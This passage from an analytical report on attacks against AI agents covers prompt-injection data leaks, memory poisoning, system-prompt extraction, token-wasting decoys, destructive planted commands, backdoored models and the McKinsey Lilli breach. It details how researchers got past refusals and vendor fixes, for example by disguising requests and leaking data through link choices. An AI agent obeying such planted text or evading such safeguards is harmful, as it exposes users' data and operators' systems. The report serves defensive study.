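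EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click from the victim. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak from the same product, fixed by Microsoft in July 2024, in which the victim had to click a link. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in real use, but that claim needs qualifying because of the earlier leak. "Weaponized" also suggests an attack on somebody, whereas Microsoft said that no customers were affected. The flaw's entry in a public vulnerability register, GCVE (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists its exploitation as "none".

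The fix closed the route Aim had found, but researchers later found other ways Copilot products could leak data. In May 2026 researchers showed that Copilot Cowork, a newer Microsoft agent, could send its user an email containing images that leaked download links for the user's files. The next month, The Next Web reported on SearchLeak, a set of three flaws the security company Varonis had discovered in Copilot's search. One click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address could have exposed a victim's emails, calendar and files.

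### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. In Radware's test, the agent had access to a Gmail account and the web. The attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions, and she only had to ask for research on her recent emails to trigger the attack. Deep Research found a name and address in another message and used its own browsing tool to send them to the attacker's site.

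This took Radware several attempts. Deep Research refused to send out personal data when asked plainly, and again when the researchers disguised the request as the user's own wish. They made progress after asking the agent about its tools and reading the reasoning it displayed. Their final version disguised both the request and the data, so the software carrying out the agent's actions did not recognise the personal details. Radware reports that this worked every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many it ran.

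In EchoLeak, the data left through a program on the victim's side, where an employer's security software might have noticed it. In ShadowLeak, it left from OpenAI's servers, so the employer would have had no record of it. The victim would have seen nothing unusual in her report.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, ChatGPT could now open a web address only in the exact form it had received, so it could no longer add stolen data to the end.

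That defence lasted only weeks. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way round it that the company reported on 26 September. The attacker supplied many ready-made addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT opened them in an order that spelled out the data. This didn't break the new rule because ChatGPT never altered an address.

The problem goes beyond the wording of the rule, because whenever an agent chooses between *n* links and an outsider can see which one it opened, the choice can carry up to log₂ *n* bits. Radware's basic set of links stood for 26 letters, ten digits and a space, so each choice could carry about 5.2 bits (log₂ 37). Sending a name and address takes a few dozen choices. To close this channel completely, a company has to stop the agent from choosing between links that an attacker can watch, even if every link is fixed in advance.

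The ZombieAgent attack could reach any account the user had connected to ChatGPT, as well as past conversations and stored memories. In the main version, the victim only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with her Gmail. Radware also showed that the attack could spread. ChatGPT sent addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker, whose server then sent the same malicious email to those addresses.

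OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. Particle News' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* says OpenAI restricted the agent from opening links from emails, with some exceptions. Because of those exceptions, the fix may be incomplete. Willison infers from the later release of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings still do not protect robustly against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security recommends that mode for people at higher risk, but says it makes the product less useful.

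### A similar leak in Claude, July 2026

In July 2026 Willison described a leak that Ayush Paul had found in Anthropic's Claude. Claude could read its memories of the user's earlier conversations and open web pages. To prevent theft, Anthropic allowed it to open only addresses the user had typed or its search tool had returned, with one exception: it could also open links on a page it had already fetched.

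Paul built a website that asked Claude to identify its user by following a series of links. The links Claude chose revealed what it remembered about the user. The user only had to make a request that led Claude to the site. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed its instructions only to Claude, so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing suspicious.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem, and paid Paul no reward. It then stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages. This is a stronger remedy than OpenAI's first one because Claude can no longer leak data through its choice of which link to follow. It also makes the tool less useful, since following links is a large part of reading the web.

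Paul's attack and ZombieAgent used the same weakness in products from different companies, six months after Radware had published it. Other leaks that Willison recorded in 2025 and 2026 also look alike:

| Product | Date of report | What could leave | Way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notion's agent | September 2025 | A client list | A search tool that accepted web addresses |
| Salesforce Agentforce | September 2025 | Sales contacts' email addresses | An image from an expired but still approved site |
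| Google Antigravity | November 2025 | Code and cloud credentials | A visit to an approved site that logs its visitors |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | The user's files | An upload to Anthropic's own approved service |

In the last three cases, and in EchoLeak, the data left through an address that the company had approved. A list of approved addresses helps only if an attacker can't collect data at any of them. Anthropic's service was trustworthy, but anybody could open an account there and receive files. Salesforce had let an approved site's registration lapse, so the researchers registered it.

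Companies' responses also varied. Willison wrote in June 2025 that they had fixed almost all such leaks promptly, though EchoLeak took five months to fix. When PromptArmor published its Antigravity demonstration, Google already listed data theft through injection as a known problem it was working to fix, so researchers who reported it could not claim a reward.

### Demonstrations and real victims

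In the same June 2025 article, Willison listed 17 reports of such leaks in products, going back to April 2023 and including EchoLeak. ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent, SearchLeak, Copilot Cowork, Paul's attack and the four cases in the table bring the total to 26. The list is far from complete, but all 26 are demonstrations by researchers, and real thefts are much harder to find.

OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that data thefts had already occurred before OpenAI's fix. That claim is probably a mistake. An AI system wrote the summary, and Radware's own report describes only tests by its researchers and mentions no victims.

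The closest thing to a confirmed theft through an agent is the Nx compromise of August 2025. Attackers put malware into Nx, a software package for programmers. The malware collected credentials from people's computers and published them through the victims' own accounts. It also looked for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and tried to run them with their permission checks off so that they would help find sensitive files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* ranks evidence by whether it comes from a laboratory, a test on a commercial service or a real event, and counts Nx as a real event.

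The attackers targeted real people and tried to use the victims' own agents against them. It is unclear how much the agents added, because the malware was already running on the computers and could steal files by itself. The attackers also did not need to plant text for an agent to find, because the malware could give the agents commands directly, as a user would.

Attackers have also published add-ons that steal data. The same paper cites an analysis of 98,380 public skills, which confirmed that 157 were malicious. One actor was responsible for 54.1 per cent of the malicious skills, some of which were built to steal data. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. This is good evidence that criminals are trying to steal data this way, but it does not show how many people lost anything.

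In larger thefts, attackers have run their own agents. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one person used agents to automate more than 100 attacks, break into 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 card records. The Spanish breach, also covered in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026), seems to be another such case. These organisations did not lose data through their own agents, so their losses don't show how often planted text works.

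None of these cases is a confirmed theft in which an attacker used text planted for an agent to steal a real victim's data. In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", but he expected it to happen eventually.

The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a victim of ShadowLeak would have had almost no way of discovering it, and EchoLeak hid its source. Microsoft and OpenAI can search their own records, so Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check it. On the other hand, researchers usually reported these flaws before publishing them, which gave criminals little time to copy the attacks. Criminals also may not yet have much reason to switch from older methods that work well, such as phishing emails and stolen passwords.

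### Theft delayed through memory

If an agent keeps notes, all three conditions do not have to hold in the same conversation. A thief's email in March might get the shop's agent to note that a customer wants copies of all her order confirmations sent to a second address. The email does not ask for any data, so the agent leaks nothing that day. When the customer places an order in June, the agent loads the note and sends her details to the thief.

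ZombieAgent included a version of this. OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connected accounts by preventing ChatGPT from using memory in a chat after it had used a connected account. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connected account afterwards. A malicious file that a victim shared once could add two rules to ChatGPT's memory, requiring it to look for the attacker's instructions at every message and to save any sensitive information the victim mentioned. Radware also got ChatGPT to give harmful advice by altering a stored medical history, without sending any data out.

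*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises a study of "sleeper" memory poisoning, in which researchers planted false memories through documents, web pages and code. In the most vulnerable model, up to 99.8 per cent of attempts to store a false memory succeeded. When an agent later retrieved a planted memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of tests.

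Neither figure is the chance that an attack will work from start to finish. That chance is a product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If an agent stores 99.8 per cent of false memories, retrieves half of them when they would matter, and acts on 75 per cent of those, the attack would succeed about 37 per cent of the time (0.998 × 0.5 × 0.75). The retrieval figure is invented, but the example shows why the results varied so much with the model and with the software that managed its memory.

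The same paper describes a separate 2026 study, which found that agents that stored and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit. The study identified four ways for text to get into memory. An agent may save text when somebody asks it to, when its system prompt requires it, when it condenses a long conversation, or when it turns past experience into a procedure. The last two are easy to miss because nobody has asked the agent to remember anything. Ordinary defences against prompt injection only partly covered memory poisoning.

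Shared memory increases the danger. In an experiment called MINJA, an attacker got false records into an agent's memory just by asking it questions, and those records later affected its answers to other people. If the shop kept one set of notes for all its customers, a single false note could expose many of them, while keeping separate notes for each customer might limit the same attack to one.

### Customers who ask for other people's data

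A customer can try to get somebody else's address without hiding any text, by asking the agent for it. She might claim to be that person or to have ordered them a present. If she deceives the agent, its reply will contain the address. The shop can't prevent this by blocking replies, because an agent that can't reply to customers is useless to them.

The protection therefore has to come from limiting what the agent can open. Dehghantanha warns that if an agent's search system doesn't check access rights, it may return documents the user isn't allowed to see. He compares this to an old flaw in websites, where changing the number in a page's address opens another customer's record. At the shop, it would be safest for the database software to identify the customer from her login and refuse to open any other record. If the model identifies her from what she writes, a convincing story may get her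 someone else's record.

Users can also try to extract the system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 per cent of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. The figure is best treated as a historical result, because the models are now several generations old and it excludes combinations where the queries recovered fewer prompts.

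More recent evidence includes no comparable rate, but Microsoft's testers and Radware both learned about an agent's tools by asking it. A user may also get the system prompt without asking the agent. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that testers used an ordinary software flaw to open a database containing the system prompts of the consulting firm's assistant.

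The harm from a stolen prompt depends on what the operator put in it. xAI published Grok's system prompts, and a shop could safely publish an instruction to be polite. A refund rule is more sensitive, because a dishonest customer would learn what to claim and how much to ask for. A database password would be worse still, since anyone who got the agent to repeat its instructions could open the database directly.

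## Disrupting an agent's service

An attacker who only wants to stop the shop's agent from working doesn't need a way to get data out, as a thief does. In a traditional denial-of-service attack, he would send the shop's website more traffic than it could handle. Attacking the agent takes fewer resources, because the amount of work it does on a request depends on what it reads along the way. A single email might keep it busy for hundreds of rounds without causing unusual traffic on the shop's network.

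The attacker can also do damage while the agent is still answering customers, by giving it pointless work. The shop pays for its model by the token, so this work adds to its bill, and the shop may eventually have to switch the agent off.

### Wasted time, missing tools and spoiled output

Vassilev and colleagues describe three techniques for making an agent unavailable through planted text. In one, an outsider gives the agent a time-consuming task to finish before it answers. The instruction can be short even if the task involves a thousand repetitions. At the shop, an outsider might send an email about a lamp that includes an instruction to check every order in the database before replying.

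An outsider can also tell the agent that it may not use one of its tools. If the shop's agent believed a false notice that the order database was closed, it would still reply to customers but couldn't tell them where their parcels were. This attack uses no extra tokens, so a shop that watched only its spending would miss it.

The remaining technique corrupts the format of the agent's output so that later steps fail. For example, planted text might make the model replace letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. An order number containing a Cyrillic "А" looks right to a person but matches nothing in the database. Planted text can also make the model start each sentence with the end-of-text marker, so the user gets an empty answer.

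Vassilev and colleagues call these three methods proofs of concept and cite the same paper for all of them. That is evidence that the methods can work, but not that they often do. Khodayari and colleagues found a mild example in real use, where web pages contained instructions to return random numbers.

An attacker can waste an agent's time without giving it an obvious instruction. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, list three ways to inflate an agent's token use: text that stays in the conversation, very long tool results, and errors that send the agent into a loop. For example, a 50-page attachment costs the shop money on every round.

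### What a loop costs

Suppose a normal request to the shop's agent takes six model calls of 5,000 tokens each, and the model costs $3 per million tokens. Now suppose a hostile email keeps the agent looping for 200 calls.

| Request | Model calls | Tokens | Cost of one request | Cost of 10,000 requests a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 6 | 30,000 | $0.09 | $900 |
| Looping | 200 | 1,000,000 | $3.00 | $30,000 |
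| Looping, with a cap of 20 calls | 20 | 100,000 | $0.30 | $3,000 |

The daily bill reaches $30,000 only if every request goes wrong. If one in a hundred did, the bill would be $1,191 (100 × $3 + 9,900 × $0.09), which the shop might attribute to a busy day.

The example assumes every call is the same size, but a real conversation grows. If the first call has *a* tokens and each round adds *b* more, then *n* calls use *na* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With *a* = 5,000 and *b* = 200, six calls use 33,000 tokens and 200 calls use 4.98 million. The loop then costs about $15, or 150 times as much as a normal request, compared with 33 times in the simpler version. Discounts for text the model has recently processed would reduce both figures.

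### Decoy problems for reasoning models

An attacker can also make a single model call expensive. A reasoning model generates intermediate steps, called reasoning tokens, before it answers. The operator pays for them, but users usually can't see them. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted difficult puzzles in documents that such models read while answering a user's question. They wanted the model to solve the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and still give the user a correct answer.

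Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the best puzzles for the attack were not the ones people find hardest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model reasons longest on problems with many small steps it can check, because it keeps finding mistakes and going back. They mostly used Markov decision processes, which involve working out the value of a series of choices. To get the model to work on the puzzle, they made a trivial detail of the answer depend on the solution.

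They tested nine models with a general-purpose decoy that could go into any document. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens for five of them on two sets of factual questions.

| Model | FreshQA, normal | FreshQA, attacked | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 (13×) | 160 | 7,440 (46×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 (13×) | 160 | 6,120 (39×) |
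| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 (6×) | 150 | 2,940 (20×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 (6×) | 220 | 4,450 (20×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 (5×) | 140 | 2,870 (20×) |

The 46-fold increase is the paper's headline figure, but it's large mainly because o1 normally uses so few tokens on a SQuAD question. The attack added about 7,000 tokens on either dataset, so the absolute increase matters more to an operator than the multiple.

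Accuracy on these two sets changed by only a few percentage points. It fell further in some tests of longer reasoning, where the attack would be easier to notice. For example, Claude 3.7's accuracy on murder mysteries fell from 80 to 66 per cent.

Attackers who put in more effort made GPT-5 use more tokens. Kumar and colleagues had a language model write new decoys based on the most effective ones so far, and fitted the decoy to the surrounding document. This raised GPT-5's token use on FreshQA to 15,500, nearly 28 times the normal amount.

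They later extended the tests to coding agents, hiding decoys in skills, README files and code. Poisoned skills worked best, increasing reasoning tokens 12.7-fold in OpenCode running on Kimi K2.6, 4.3-fold in Codex on GPT-5.4 and 2.8-fold in Claude Code on Sonnet 4.5. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17-fold, which doesn't match its detailed results. The agents also used tokens to write extra files for solving the puzzles. Claude Code's output rose from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens. All the finished programs still passed their tests.

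Newer models do not use fewer reasoning tokens under attack. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. A model that reasons more in general may also reason more about decoys.

*CODE* (2026) describes a related attack on systems that search a collection of documents, in which planted contradictions prolong the model's deliberation.

### Tools that keep an agent busy

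A decoy in a single model call can make the model generate at most *M* tokens, where *M* is its output limit. An attack that forces *n* calls can make it generate up to *nM*. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this with a malicious tool server. The tool performed its task but returned the result only after the agent had completed a series of pointless verification steps, each of which required it to write a long text.

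They tested six models in a simulator. On one set of tasks, Mistral Large normally produced 87 tokens per request, but under attack it produced 57,255, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase for any model was about 66-fold. Between 76 and 96 per cent of the attacks both triggered the long exchange and ended with a correct answer.

This attack also slowed the service for other users. A server keeps its working data for every open conversation in the memory of its graphics processors. The attack raised the share of this memory in use from under 1 per cent to between 35 and 74 per cent, and ordinary requests on the same machines ran at about half their usual speed. OverThink's decoys barely affected speed in the same test.

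Caps on tokens or tool calls limited the cost but did not stop the attack, which used as much of the allowance as it could. In the example, the cap of 20 calls would still leave the shop paying $3,000 a day instead of $900.

The 658-fold figure is a poor guide to what a real operator would pay. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) built a similar attack into a skill for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and ran it in a full installation with commercial models. The attack increased input tokens by 2.7 to 16.4 times. The costs below are for the most aggressive version, at list prices from July 2026.

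| Model | Normal request | Request under attack | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8× |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4× |

The multiples are smaller partly because a normal OpenClaw request is already large, at 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. The program sends the model its instructions and every installed skill on each call. The agents also found shortcuts. DeepSeek V4 Flash soon wrote a small script to produce the text the skill required, so making that text 40 times longer hardly changed the cost. The multiples are approximate because the normal requests were typical ones, not the same task without the attack.

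In the most aggressive version of the attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not return the expected result. The user would have paid about a dollar and got nothing useful, so the attack would have denied them service as well as wasted their money.

A tool can cause an agent to loop even when its output is accurate. In an example from *OverServe* (2026), a tool correctly reports whether two records match, while background updates keep changing them. In each of two runs, an agent made 42 calls, 38 of them just to check the status.

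### Who would notice

Kumar and colleagues tested three programs meant to detect hostile input (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard), and none flagged their decoys. A decoy such as a Sudoku contains nothing offensive or secret, so a filter looking for forbidden content has little to detect.

Zhou and colleagues got a different result when they gave two safety models the full record of a task. Both models often flagged OverThink-style decoys, perhaps because a puzzle looks out of place in the record of an unrelated task. But they flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks that used a malicious tool, where the wasted work looked like part of the tool's procedure. Asking the agent's own model whether it should stop worked no better.

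A user might notice the delay. In Dong and Lu's recorded runs, the attack added 56 seconds on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a variant added 24 seconds on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The user might also see the repeated tool calls in a chat window, but in a scheduled task running overnight, the attack might go unnoticed until somebody checked the logs or the bill.

### Deleting files

An attacker can do more lasting damage by getting an agent to destroy something it depends on. A shop can stop a looping agent and restart it within minutes, but if the agent deletes the order database, the shop needs a backup to recover it.

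The best-known attempt involved Amazon Q, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that programmers can install as an extension to their code editor. In July 2025, someone inserted a prompt into the extension's public source code telling the agent to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. Anyone can propose changes to that code, but AWS is supposed to approve them before they are added. AWS said that an access token in its build system had excessive permissions, which let the person add the prompt directly. AWS then shipped the prompt to users in version 1.84.0.

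AWS withdrew that version and released a clean one. It said a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running, so the code had not changed any customer's systems. The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that the code was deliberately defective and meant as a warning about Amazon's security. Either way, the attack failed because of a fault in the attacker's code, after the company's review process had let it through.

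In April 2026, Forcepoint found a web page containing a command to delete files and folders without asking for confirmation. The command could take effect only if an agent visited the page. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint thought that coding agents such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code could pick it up while researching a task. An agent that can only summarise pages could read the same command without doing harm. The text apparently targeted backups, so an agent that obeyed could also have destroyed the operator's means of recovering from other damage.

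### An agent that talks about only one subject

Some attacks leave an agent running but useless. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) includes such a case in b3, a security test for the models that agents run on. An attacker plants text in the memory of a personal assistant called MindfulChat to make it talk only about Winnie-the-Pooh. The paper classes this as denial of service, under the heading "content hijacking".

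Each test in b3 freezes an agent just before one model call, inserts an attack and scores the model's output from 0 to 1. The tests cover ten imaginary applications, each with three levels of defence: a basic system prompt, a stronger one, and the basic prompt with the model also judging its own output. To collect attacks, Bazinska and colleagues ran a game in which 947 people submitted 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers kept the best 210 and ran them five times each on 34 models. A model's vulnerability score is its average over all the tests, and a lower score is better.

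Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score on b3. Larger models were not consistently safer, but turning on reasoning made most models safer. However, reasoning also exposes operators to OverThink, and b3 does not measure how many tokens an attack wastes.

The models' rankings also changed with the type of task, and denial of service was one of six types, so an operator shouldn't assume that a model that protects data well will also stay available. But b3's evidence about denial of service comes entirely from MindfulChat. Each model faced 21 attacks on it, repeated five times at each of three levels of defence, which gave 315 scored answers. All of these attacks test whether planted memories can make a model fixate on one subject, so the results are little evidence of whether the same model would loop, lose a tool or delete a file.

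The Pooh attack is certainly objective diversion, but whether it is also denial of service is debatable. It leaves the user with an assistant that can't help her with anything else, and because the text is in the assistant's memory, the problem may return in every new conversation. That degrades the service enough to count as an attack on the system too.

However, almost any diversion degrades the service a little. When the lamp seller gets the shop's agent to advertise his website, one customer doesn't get her answer, but calling this a denial of service would be misleading. One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the attacker would be just as happy if somebody switched the agent off. A saboteur who chose Winnie-the-Pooh at random would be, but the lamp seller wouldn't, because he needs the agent to talk.

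By that test, b3's scoring is closer to measuring diversion. The program compares each sentence of the answer with a short description of Winnie-the-Pooh and his friends, and it lowers the score for very short answers. An attack that made MindfulChat return nothing would score close to zero, even though the user would have lost the service.

### The record of real incidents

There is even less evidence of real disruption than of real data theft, which did have victims in the Nx compromise. The Amazon Q prompt reached real users, but AWS says it harmed none of them. Infosecurity Magazine reports no victims of the deletion text, and the studies of wasted tokens are all experiments. Bazinska and colleagues looked for real vulnerabilities resembling each of their ten applications. For MindfulChat they list two blog posts about ChatGPT, one about persistent denial of service and the other about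 data theft.

Criminals may have less reason to disrupt an agent than to steal data, since they can sell the data but gain nothing directly from a shop's wasted tokens. A competitor or an extortionist might have a motive. Some incidents may also go unrecognised, because a looping agent looks like a bug and a high bill looks like heavy use. Reporting duties would reveal only some of these incidents. Under EU law, a shop may have to report the destruction of personal data as a breach, but it doesn't have to report an unexpected bill for tokens.

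## Why both kinds depend on hostile input or a flaw in the system

The lamp seller, the data thief and the saboteur want different things from the shop's agent, but none of them is in charge of it. It seems to follow that each of them needs either hostile input or a system flaw, meaning a weakness in the software, permissions or configuration around the model. The argument has four premises:

1. What an agent does depends on its instructions, its inputs and its permissions.
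2. Someone who misuses an agent without owning it must therefore change at least one of these.
3. Changing the inputs in order to misuse the agent means giving it hostile input.
4. Changing the instructions or permissions takes a system flaw, because the operator would not willingly give up control of them.

If the argument is sound, anything that keeps out hostile input or repairs flaws will help against both kinds of misuse, so the shop doesn't have to guess what an attacker wants.

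### Testing the premises

Premise 1 should also list the model, because an agent's behaviour depends on it too. With the same prompt, inputs and tools, one model may refuse a request that another carries out. Adding the model corrects the premise, but it also adds something an attacker might change. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who can change a model's parameters or insert examples into its training data.

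Premise 2 assumes that misuse works by changing what the agent does. That is true of diversion by definition, but not of every attack on the system. The stranger who copies the order database through an unprotected connection never interacts with the agent. He still needs a flaw because the shop never meant to let him in, so the conclusion holds for him, but for a reason that isn't in the argument.

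The person who sends 50,000 ordinary-looking questions overnight is a harder case. The agent answers each question as the shop wants, so no single message is hostile. The shop could perhaps have limited questions per customer, and we could call the missing limit a flaw, but someone with thousands of accounts could stay below any such limit, and every service has a finite capacity. The claim covers floods only if "hostile input" includes messages that do harm only through their number. That is a reasonable extension, but a filter that checks messages one at a time would not catch them.

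Premise 3 is almost true by definition, because whether input is hostile depends on its author's purpose. A customer who lies about a broken lamp gives the agent hostile input, even if an honest customer has sent the same words. The shop can therefore use the premise to identify where an attack comes in, but not to recognise one.

An attack can also need both hostile input and a flaw. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was real. Another extension in the same browser could exploit this flaw with hostile input, a fake click that made Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the problem as high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

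### Lilli, March 2026

The best-documented example for premise 4 is Lilli, an internal AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey launched in 2023. McKinsey staff use it to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. In March 2026 CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, published an account of breaking into Lilli, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*.

On 28 February CodeWall pointed its own hacking agent at Lilli without giving the agent a password. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where one program can send requests to another. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of those wrote users' searches to a database.

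That endpoint was open to SQL injection, an attack in which outside text becomes part of a command in SQL, a language for working with databases. McKinsey's programmers had guarded against the usual form by using parameterised queries for the searches themselves. But every item in a request also has a name, and the software pasted those names straight into the command. According to CodeWall, its agent could read and write the entire database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that this had cost $20 in tokens.

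The database also held Lilli's system prompts, so write access would have given an intruder control of the platform's instructions.

| Access | What an intruder could do with it | Kind of misuse | What CodeWall reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading chats and files | Copy the firm's private work | Attack on the system | 46.5 million messages and 728,000 files within reach |
| Reading system prompts | Learn Lilli's rules and what it refuses to do | Attack on the system, and useful preparation for diversion | 95 sets of prompts and model settings |
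| Rewriting system prompts | Change the advice Lilli gives to consultants | Diversion | Possible, but no rewrite reported |
| Deleting records | Stop the service | Attack on the system | No disruption caused |

An intruder could also have combined the two kinds. CodeWall points out that the intruder could have rewritten the prompt to make Lilli include confidential information in its answers, which consultants might then have copied into client documents.

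None of this required deceiving Lilli's model. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, called the causes classic application-security failures that happened to reach an AI system. *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) reports that Promptfoo, a company that tests AI software, also saw a conventional failure, which reached unusually far because McKinsey kept prompts, reference material, settings and user histories in the same place.

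### What CodeWall proved

McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed the problem within hours of learning about it. It told The Stack that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher, or any other unauthorised party, had accessed client data or confidential client information.

The security analyst Edward Kiledjian thinks CodeWall probably found a serious flaw but overstated what it had shown. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), he objects that the company does not clearly distinguish between data its agent could have reached, data it opened and data it took. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its large totals might count database rows rather than records the agent retrieved. Kiledjian also doubts that the company gave enough technical detail to support the two-hour figure. He rejects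 its claim that a rewritten prompt "leaves no log trail", because whether it leaves one depends on what the victim's database records.

Kiledjian had no access to McKinsey's systems either, so he can show only that the evidence is missing. CodeWall had a product to sell. But Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the article before agreeing on a publication date. If that is true, the article is unlikely to contain a major fabrication.

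CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts conflict less than they seem to. CodeWall says that the agent retrieved live data, beginning with an employee's identifier. McKinsey's statement was about clients, and the company didn't deny that the agent saw employees' records or system prompts. But McKinsey didn't confirm that the flaw allowed write access, so the conclusion that one weakness made both kinds of misuse possible depends on CodeWall's word. That conclusion is technically plausible, and Kiledjian treats the danger to the prompts as real.

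Whether CodeWall was allowed to do this is also unsettled. McKinsey has a public policy inviting researchers to report weaknesses, and Price said his company considered it explicit authorisation. Kiledjian replies that such a policy is not blanket permission to go through a live database, and that nobody had confirmed Lilli was within its scope. An April update to *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* described the test as part of McKinsey's programme, which it said covered designated systems, but did not specify whether Lilli was one.

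### Insiders with real authority

Premise 4 is that nobody can change an agent's instructions without a system flaw. If xAI's account is right, the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 fits this premise, because someone bypassed the review process.

But suppose the shop employs a manager to write its system prompt, and she changes it so that the agent recommends her brother's lamps. She used her own password and access that her job requires. The shop could require a second person to approve each change, but a small shop may not have one, and two people can conspire. If we called trusting her the flaw, "flaw" would mean only "whatever allowed this to happen", and the claim could never be false.

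An insider with real authority is therefore a counterexample to the claim. A thief who has tricked the manager into revealing her password is a less clear counterexample. The shop's software can't distinguish him from her, but it could have asked for a second proof of identity. The missing check is a configuration flaw in a slightly loose sense of the word.

### Poisoned components

An attacker can also tamper with something before the shop installs it. The Amazon Q incident began with an ordinary system flaw, an access token with too many permissions, but a dishonest supplier can do the tampering without breaking in.

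Vassilev and colleagues describe models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase triggers. Backdoors can survive further training by a customer, and even additional safety training. The attacker may not need to supply the model. Some training datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content.

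Suppose the shop builds its agent on such a model and configures everything correctly. A customer later types the trigger by chance, and the agent gives her a false answer even though her message wasn't hostile. The weakness is in the model, whereas a system flaw, strictly defined, is in the software, permissions or configuration around it.

The claim still holds in this case if we count the model as part of the system, which we should do anyway after correcting premise 1. The backdoor is then a flaw that the attacker created. But "flaw" no longer implies that the operator did something wrong, because the shop may have checked its supplier as carefully as anyone could expect and still have bought a model with a backdoor.

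### Requests that nobody forbade

A user needs no trick to get an agent to carry out a harmful request that both the operator and the developer permit. This isn't an exception to the claim about diversion, because such a request, like the one for the neighbour's photograph, isn't diversion.

The case is different if the operator never wrote the rule but would obviously have objected. If the shop's system prompt doesn't mention scam emails, a customer who gets the agent to write some has still deliberately gone outside the purpose the shop set. Her request is hostile input, even though it contains no deception and a filter looking for jailbreaks wouldn't catch it. The missing rule may also be a flaw in the configuration, but no shop can write down everything it doesn't want.

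These cases show that the claim depends heavily on its definitions. If "misuse" means all deliberate harm, as it does in Marchal and colleagues' study of media reports, then much misuse requires neither hostile input nor a flaw in the system.

### Owners of unrestricted models

A criminal who runs his own agent can write its instructions, choose its permissions and give it any input he likes. CodeWall had the same control over its own agent, which was built to break into systems. When that agent entered Lilli, it was doing what CodeWall wanted, so it had not been diverted.

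If no developer's rules apply to the model, the claim doesn't cover the criminal. But many developers publish a model's weights with conditions on its use, and this creates a real exception. Vassilev and colleagues describe how someone who controls a model can train it further to remove its refusals. If he then uses it in a way the developer forbade, he has diverted the agent without hostile input. He also needed no flaw in the system, because the developer had given him the weights.

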